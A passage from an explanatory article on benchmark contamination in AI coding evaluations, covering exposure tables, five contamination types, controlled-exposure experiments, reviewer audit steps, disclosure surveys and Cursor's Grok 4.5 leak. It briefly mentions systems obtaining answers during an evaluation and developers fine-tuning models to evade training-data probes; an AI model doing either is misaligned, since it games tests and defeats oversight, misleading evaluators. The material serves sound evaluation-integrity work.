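An exposure table alone can't establish the last claim, which concerns the score itself. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, explain that training exposure and weak tests need separate checks, because a new problem can have weak tests and a problem with strong tests can have its solution in the training data. They cite an audit of 877 fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all the developers' available tests, 68 of the fixes failed.

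They also warn that a test used to choose a program is no longer independent evidence that the program works. In one experiment, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fixes that passed a set of generated tests failed the benchmark's withheld tests. The share rose to 25.5% after the model used the generated tests to revise its fixes. Likewise, approval by the invented system's verifier is not independent evidence that a program works, because the system used that approval to choose the program.

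A score could still reflect ability if the system had seen some of the problems, as long as seeing them didn't affect the score. The fifth claim therefore doesn't strictly require the fourth, but a team that can't establish the fourth has to show that exposure had little effect.

The invented team can truthfully publish this statement: "We found copies of 8 of the 300 final problems in our fine-tuning and verifier data. The system solved 61.0% of all 300 problems and 60.3% of the 292 for which we found no copies. We do not know which of the 300 the base model had already seen." It should report the search method and the result of the hand check alongside. It can add that no score on the final problems influenced its choices, because the logs support that. It cannot call all 300 problems "held out", because it trained on copies of 8 of them.

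### Contamination that matching cannot find

Copies are only one way for the wrong kind of information to reach a system. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato describe five types of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only the first. In the first four, the system receives information during training about the problem itself, the material behind it, a later event that settled it, or the general pattern it follows. In the fifth, it obtains answers during the evaluation.

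*Direct* contamination means the training data contains a benchmark problem in any form, including a paraphrase or translation. A private test set prevents this for as long as it stays private.

*Derivative* contamination comes from the material used to build a benchmark. For example, a private repair task may be based on a public bug report. Even if the task never leaks, a model may have trained on the report and the discussion below it. The remedy is to record the origin of every problem and to prefer problems whose full answer does not appear in any single source.

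*Temporal* contamination occurs when the answer to a problem becomes known after the problem is written but before the model's training ends. A repair task is vulnerable to this if the model trained on a later version of the software. GPT-5.2's knowledge of a parameter that Django added later is probably an example. To avoid this, evaluators need problems that nobody had solved by the model's training cutoff. Checking a problem's origin doesn't help, because the problem's sources are older than the answer.

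*Distributional* contamination can affect even a new problem. If a model has trained on thousands of similar exercises, it may fill in a familiar template without the reasoning that the benchmark is meant to measure. Evaluators can test for this by changing names and numbers and adding irrelevant details, then comparing scores on the original and altered problems. They should choose the alterations before scoring. A difference in scores is evidence of distributional contamination only if it is larger than chance would explain, and even then it is not proof.

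*Acquired* contamination means that the system obtains answers while the evaluation is running.

The argument about private test sets is convincing for benchmarks built from public material, such as SWE-bench. It is weaker for short exercises that annotators invent from scratch, because these have no source document or later event that could leak. A private test set prevents most of what can go wrong in training for such exercises. Distributional contamination is also hard to separate from ordinary learning, since practicing grid problems is a legitimate way to get better at them. The paper sets no universal threshold for this contamination and makes the judgment depend on the ability the benchmark claims to measure.

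The invented project's table covers only part of this list:

| Type | Entry for the invented project |
|---|---|
| Direct | Found for 8 problems; unknown for the base model |
| Derivative | Unknown: the team did not trace the material behind the problems |
| Temporal | Not applicable: the problems are self-contained exercises |
| Distributional | Unknown: the team did not test altered versions |
| Acquired | Not applicable to this run: the system had no tools or network access |

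*Benchmark Contamination* recommends giving a reason for each "unknown". The information may be unverifiable, someone may be withholding it, or nobody may have looked. In this project, the team cannot verify the base model's exposure, but it could test altered versions of the problems itself. With the reasons listed, readers can see which gaps the team could still close.

#### Why each run needs its own entry

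The first four types depend on the benchmark and the model's training data, so an auditor can assess them once for each model. Acquired contamination also depends on what the system could access and what it did in a particular run. If the invented team later gave its system access to documentation, the "not applicable" in the last row would no longer hold, even though the model and the 300 problems would be the same.

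The benchmark's authors therefore can't certify this entry for everyone who uses the benchmark. The evaluator who publishes the score has to certify it, using records of the run and of the limits on the system's access. Instructing the system not to look for answers is not enough, because the certificate would then depend on the system following the instruction. These records are still needed when the problems are new.

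Acquired contamination is hard to classify from published documents. In the paper's audit, the two coders had eighteen remaining disagreements about it, ten of which were about whether it could occur at all in the evaluation described. An exposure table should therefore give a reason for any "not applicable" entry, such as the absence of tools. None of the 38 documents in the audit addressed all five types of contamination.

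### How much exposure changes a score

An exposure entry records that a component used a problem, but not how much that use changed the score. To measure the change, researchers need to compare results on the same problems with and without exposure.

#### An experiment with controlled exposure

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) sets up such a comparison with 2,048 new tasks, half in Python and half in SQL. Each task leaves one value in a program open and offers four candidates. A Python task might ask for the minimum score at which to keep a record, with 4, 6, 8 and 10 as the choices. Software inserts the model's choice and runs the program on hidden data. Only one candidate passes every test, and nothing in the task reveals which, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess.

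Singh then trained two versions of each model, one with the answers to half of the tasks in its training data and the other with the answers to the rest. Each answer appeared 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. Every task therefore has one result from a version trained on its answer and one from a version that wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't distort the comparison.

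| Model | Language | Correct without exposure | Correct with exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

The gains did not depend on exact wording. They were 3.21 to 10.31 points on paraphrased tasks and 2.80 to 5.60 points on tasks in which Singh had also changed the names of tables, columns or data fields. Removing exact copies from training data would therefore not remove the whole effect.

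Even the most affected model chose wrongly on nearly two thirds of the tasks whose answers it had seen. This makes the invented project's 58.7% look pessimistic, because that figure rests on the assumption that exposure caused every success on a flagged problem.

The sizes of these gains don't transfer directly to a real benchmark, though. Singh scaled down the effect of the extra training by factors between 0.28 and 0.44 when running the models, which probably made the gains smaller. The models also had to pick one of four values instead of writing a whole program. Ability played no part because nobody could work out the answers, but on a real benchmark, exposure can't improve the result on problems that a model would solve anyway. The experiment used a single training run for each version and covered only fine-tuning, so the effect of exposure during pretraining could be quite different.

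#### Statements, solutions and pairs

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, tested how the effects of contamination depend on which parts of a problem are in the training data. They compared four kinds of exposure. In input-only exposure, the training data contains the task but not its answer, and in output-only exposure it contains the answer but not the task. In unpaired exposure, it contains both in separate places, and in paired exposure it contains them together. The tasks were translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description and describing code in words.

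Yang and colleagues used two methods, depending on the size of the model. They pretrained versions of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with and without the test material, then fine-tuned both versions of each. LLaMA and StarCoder were too large to retrain, so the team searched the models' public training data and built sets of 100 examples for each task. As a control, they rewrote each example with different function and variable names.

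Input-only, output-only and unpaired exposure had no statistically significant effect on any of the four models. Paired exposure raised the scores of LLaMA and StarCoder by 4.07% to 16.94%. The renaming can't easily explain this rise, because the same kind of renaming had no significant effect in the other three conditions.

These are relative changes in BLEU and METEOR, two measures of how closely an output resembles a reference text. StarCoder's largest gain was on describing Java code in words, where BLEU rose from 9.92 to 11.60. A model that has memorised a reference will produce text that resembles it, so the change in pass@1 could be quite different.

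Fine-tuning can make earlier paired exposure matter much less, at least in a small model such as GPT-2. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning it, exposure raised its BLEU score for writing Java from 2.15 to 4.72. After fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes, exposure made no significant difference. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the advantage was clear for about the first five passes and then faded.

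Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need not remove unpaired or partial copies before pretraining. That goes further than their evidence. With 100 examples per task, they could easily have missed small effects, and repeating each experiment five times doesn't make up for the small sample. In the larger models, they tested unpaired exposure only on translation. All four models are also old by current standards.

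An exposure table should record whether a component was exposed to the statement and solution together. Riddell and colleagues searched only for solutions, yet StarCoderBase did far better on the MBPP problems whose solutions they found. Some of those solutions may have appeared beside a description of the task, which an entry of "solution seen" would not show.

#### The number of copies

The entry should also give the number of copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained dozens of models on data with different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. Matton and colleagues counted about 100 copies of the median HumanEval problem on public GitHub. If code behaves like mathematics in this respect, the training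 data of a model trained on unfiltered GitHub code could have contained enough copies to raise its HumanEval score substantially.

The invented team could measure the effect of its own copies by removing them from the fine-tuning and verifier data, retraining, and comparing the results on the 8 flagged problems. Retraining would be a lot of work to explain a difference of at most 2.3 points. The base model's exposure could matter far more, but only its developer could repeat the pretraining without the 300 problems.

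## Checking an exposure table made by someone else

Developers fill in exposure tables for their own systems, and a clean table makes their score look better, so readers benefit when someone outside the project checks the entries. This reviewer should try to reproduce the table from the project's files, because a wrong entry can look as plausible as a right one.

### A reviewer's procedure

The check has six steps:

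1. Get the list of problems that each component used, with a hash of every statement and the exact version of every source dataset. The list should describe the data after filtering. A dataset's name is not enough, since its maintainers may have added or removed problems.
2. Rebuild the splits by running the developer's code on those versions, and compare the result with the lists.
3. Rerun the matching, first with the developer's own thresholds to see whether the counts agree, then with a few planted copies to see whether the search finds them.
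4. Read the code that loads the data. *ReMaRL*'s inspection of other projects turned up one loader with no overlap filter. A reviewer should also look for code that switches to another file or split when the intended one is missing.
5. Compare the code with the run logs, which show what a run actually loaded.
6. Look for components that the table leaves out.

Simple arithmetic is often enough to find a mismatch between the logs and the table. Suppose a developer reports three passes over 20,000 problems, with 32 problems in each training step. One pass takes 625 steps, so the run should end at step 1,875. If the log ends at step 2,000, the model trained on 4,000 more examples than the table shows. The developer may have restarted the run after a crash, or added a dataset without recording it.

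Missing components are harder to find. The reviewer can search the code, configuration files and version history for the benchmark's name, then check that every use has a row in the table. The reviewer can also compare the table with the published results. For example, if the table records one evaluation on the final test but the paper compares eight variants of the system on that test, the table omits at least seven evaluations.

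### Private data and private weights

Many developers won't release their training data, but a reviewer can still do part of the work:

| Check | What remains possible when the training data is private |
|---|---|
| Problem lists | The developer can publish identifiers for public problems and hashes for the rest |
| Rebuilt splits | Only for components that drew on public datasets |
| Matching | Identical statements only, by comparing hashes |
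| Loading code | Everything, if the developer publishes the code |
| Run logs | Dates, step counts and file checksums, if the developer shares them |
| Missing components | A search of papers, model cards and public code |

The owner of a private benchmark and the owner of private training data can compare hashes to look for identical problems without showing each other any text. Both must normalise their text in the same way. They should also add a shared secret key to the hash, or an outsider could guess a short statement by hashing likely candidates. A comparison of hashes supports only an entry such as "no identical statement".

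If only the weights are private, the reviewer can still run every check on the data, but can't confirm that the logged run produced the model that got the published score. Probing the model through its public service helps a little, but Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that a developer could defeat such probes by fine-tuning the model to avoid revealing its training data.

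A third party with confidential access could close many of these gaps. An auditor who sees the training files and the private test could attest to the following:

- the checksums of the files and the dates of the logs
- the number of matches between the two, with the method and threshold
- the number of times the developer ran the final test
- the agreement between the files in the logs and the files searched

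The auditor can't attest that the developer handed over every file, although copying the logs directly from the training system makes it harder for the developer to leave one out. The auditor's statement should therefore list what the auditor saw and who paid for the work.

Attestation would help most with the base model. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that an evaluator working alone can usually determine whether two of its five types of contamination occurred, by altering problems and by reading records of the run. For the other three, the evidence is often pretraining data or a verified training cutoff, which only the model's provider has.

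### Rebuilt records and original records

A reviewer often starts work long after training has finished, when some of the files are gone. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had this problem when they checked their own older experiments. They had compared ways of choosing a checkpoint across 81 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and common-sense questions, and wanted to know whether any validation questions had also been in the training data.

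Their current code assigns questions to training or validation by a fixed hash rule and keeps all variants of a question together. They reran it on the source files they still had, which contained about 3,000 records for each of three kinds of question. No original question or exact wording appeared in both training and validation.

That result describes what the current code does with the surviving files. It applies to an old run only if the run used the same files and settings. Saved settings and logs indicate that 63 of the 81 runs did. The other 18 were imported runs without complete records, and one model's original source file was missing. Chang and colleagues therefore decline to certify which questions every run trained on.

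The rebuilt split is good evidence, but it is not an original record, such as a list of problem identifiers that the training software saves as it loads the problems. Even for the 63 runs, the surviving evidence confirms the settings but does not list the examples used. An accurate entry would be "none, by rebuilt split; settings confirmed for 63 of 81 runs". If the entry were only "none", a reader would assume that somebody had kept a list.

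Chang and colleagues also trained 12 new models and fixed the procedure for these in advance. They checked that the training, validation and test questions were separate, and they chose checkpoints before scoring any on the test. A reviewer of these runs therefore has much less to reconstruct. A team can also prove to a sceptic that it made its choices before the test by giving someone else a dated hash of them beforehand.

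Their search for test questions in the fine-tuning data is a good model for the matching step. It flagged none of the 5,819 evaluation questions, but it did find the duplicates they had planted to test it. They say the search could miss reworded questions and can't rule out exposure of the base model.

### How many developers report overlap

Few developers publish enough information for a reviewer to begin a check. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the main language models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had published a figure for the overlap between training and test data and clearly described how it was measured. Nine passed, four through open data and five through published figures. The researchers didn't assess whether the methods were sound.

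Later surveys found no model that met a stricter standard:

| Survey | Sample | Standard | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Klyman and colleagues | 30 models, 2024 | Open training data, or an overlap figure with its method | 9 |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 2025 | Adequate disclosure of overlap with the company's evaluations | 0 |
| Islam and Zaman | 41 model entries, 2026 | The same indicator, applied to pretraining data | 0 |

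The second row comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the indicators changed between the two editions. The third row comes from *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which applies 24 of those indicators to individual models.

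The drop from nine to zero partly reflects a change in criteria, so it doesn't show that developers have stopped reporting overlap. Llama 3.1 passed the first survey but failed the third, because Islam and Zaman gave no credit for overlap figures that covered only some of a model's evaluations. OLMo passed the first because its training data is public. That doesn't satisfy the third survey's indicator, but it makes OLMo very useful to a reader who wants to recompute the overlap.

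Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases of the same model family. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. A new release can disclose less about some items even when its total score stays level. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both met 17 of the 24 requirements, but OLMo 3 gained three and lost three, including the requirement to disclose which other models it depended on. A reviewer therefore shouldn't copy a base model's entries from the table for an earlier version unless the developer states that they still apply.

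### Scoring disclosures with a checklist

Surveys like these depend on people judging whether each document meets a requirement. *Benchmark Contamination* measured how well two coders agreed on these judgments. Both used the same manual, which neither had helped design. They coded 41 documents. The disclosure rates below cover the 38 that remained after exclusions, and the agreement figures cover the 29 that both coders included after a pilot round.

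| Type of contamination | Specific safeguard stated | Any mention | Coders gave the same score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

The rates for acquired contamination use only the 21 documents in which the system could have reached outside information during the test.

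Kappa was 0.00 despite 79% agreement because the coders scored almost every document "absent" for derivative contamination. Two coders who nearly always write "absent" will agree most of the time by chance, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. The study therefore can't show whether coders would agree on documents that do report a safeguard.

The low figure for acquired contamination is probably due to the coders' disputes over whether this type could occur at all. Rarity doesn't explain it, because a second statistic that is less sensitive to rare scores was also below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

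The percentages are based on very few documents. The 5% for direct contamination represents two documents. The 5% for acquired contamination represents a single document, which one of the two coders had wanted to exclude from the study. A different pair of coders could easily have reported twice the rate or none.

If one reviewer gives an exposure table seven points out of ten, the next may give it a different score. It is better to report each item separately, quote the sentence that supports each score, and decide whether an item applies before looking for it. A second reviewer should score at least a sample without seeing the first reviewer's scores.

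A checklist also can't show whether a statement is true. A developer who writes "none" without searching gets the same mark as one who searched for a month. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a system for combining published evaluation records, scores each benchmark on how complete its documentation is. Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score as proof of a rigorous evaluation. The current format includes contamination only in free-text notes that don't count towards completeness, so a record could get full marks without mentioning it.

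### Cursor's disclosure about Grok 4.5

Outsiders can check little about a private benchmark, so they depend on what its owner reveals. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, builds its own benchmark, CursorBench. Engineers save real requests they made to a model, together with the code changes they eventually submitted. These tasks come from internal code, so a model is less likely to have trained on them.

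In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they trained together. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as SpaceXAI's first release since it bought Cursor. Cursor discloses in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an older copy of Cursor's own code, which helps the model on CursorBench. Cursor says that the exact impact is unclear and that it has removed the data for future models. It left CursorBench out of the announcement's results.

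Keeping the tasks private protected them from other companies but not from the benchmark's owner. The leaked material was the code behind the tasks, so this is derivative contamination.

Cursor deserves credit for the disclosure. Nobody outside Cursor could have found the leak by matching the training data against the tasks, because both were private. The footnote identifies the benchmark, the material and the direction of the effect. In the audit above, only 11% of documents mentioned derivative contamination.

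The criticism is that Cursor published the score anyway. Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2 placed Grok 4.5 seventh, at 66.7%, with an asterisk and a note below the table. The results caption on Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 also included CursorBench. The scores were so close that a small advantage could change the order. If exposure added three points to each of Grok 4.5's scores, its best entry would rank twelfth without them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's leaderboard, and anyone who copies a score from a table can leave out the asterisk.

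Cursor could have listed the score below the ranking, where readers would not have assumed it was comparable to the others. Leaving it out would have hidden information that some users want.

A reviewer would still have three questions for Cursor, starting with which tasks the snapshot affected. Cursor knows when its engineers submitted each change, so it could compare those dates with the snapshot's date and publish separate scores for the tasks whose answers were in the snapshot and for the rest.

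The reviewer should also ask about the recorded sessions. Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with the tool, and CursorBench tasks come from real Cursor sessions. The footnote covers the codebase but not these sessions, so the entry for the sessions should be "unknown".

Finally, deleting the files doesn't rule out exposure in a later model that starts from Grok 4.5's weights. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new base model for that version, but the reviewer should ask which weights Grok 4.6 started from. Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0, which has new, longer tasks, includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but no longer lists Grok 4.5.

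### Audit trails for leaderboards

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants disclosures like Cursor's to become a condition of publishing any score. The proposed rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would travel with the score and cover four things:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the task description omits
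- the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, for example, OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the test contained or how it was vetted.

The main example is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its reasons for abandoning the benchmark but not its verdict on each task, and it did the same with SWE-bench Pro. Without those verdicts, others can't compute a score on only the tasks it judged sound.

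An audit trail would help anyone who reads a score as a measure of what a model can do. It may help buyers less if they mostly care which model is best, since contamination may not change that. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by reanalysing public results. But a leak that affects only one model, as at Cursor, is more likely to change the order than one that affects them all.

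The objection that the trail takes too much work is stronger for some parts than for others. Human review takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five software engineers read every task it had flagged. Automatic records take very little. *L20-Edu-135M*, a 2026 project that trained a small language model on a single graphics processor, kept a list of exact dataset versions and logged how many training examples its overlap filter rejected. The final filter removed 23, and the log lists the benchmark each one matched. Large companies can keep such a log too, since a project this small did.

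Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold tasks and source code, but a weak one for withholding counts, dates and methods. Cursor disclosed its leak without revealing any tasks. If readers need more than the company's word, an outside auditor can inspect the tasks in confidence.

The most serious difficulty is the risk of exposing test items, particularly the hidden requirements. Publishing a list of what the tests check but the task descriptions omit would give future models part of the answer. While a benchmark is still in use, its owners should instead add the missing requirements to the task descriptions, so that every system gets them, and publish only the number of tasks they changed. They can release the verdict on each task when they retire the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has already reached that point, since its tasks and tests are public and OpenAI no longer uses it, so publishing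 the verdicts would expose almost nothing new.

Ganhotra's trail mainly describes the benchmark. A leaderboard's operator can't fill in the rest, because only the model's developer has the records of selection and test runs. The operator could ask for an exposure table with each submission, and mark the selection row "unknown" when a developer doesn't send one.
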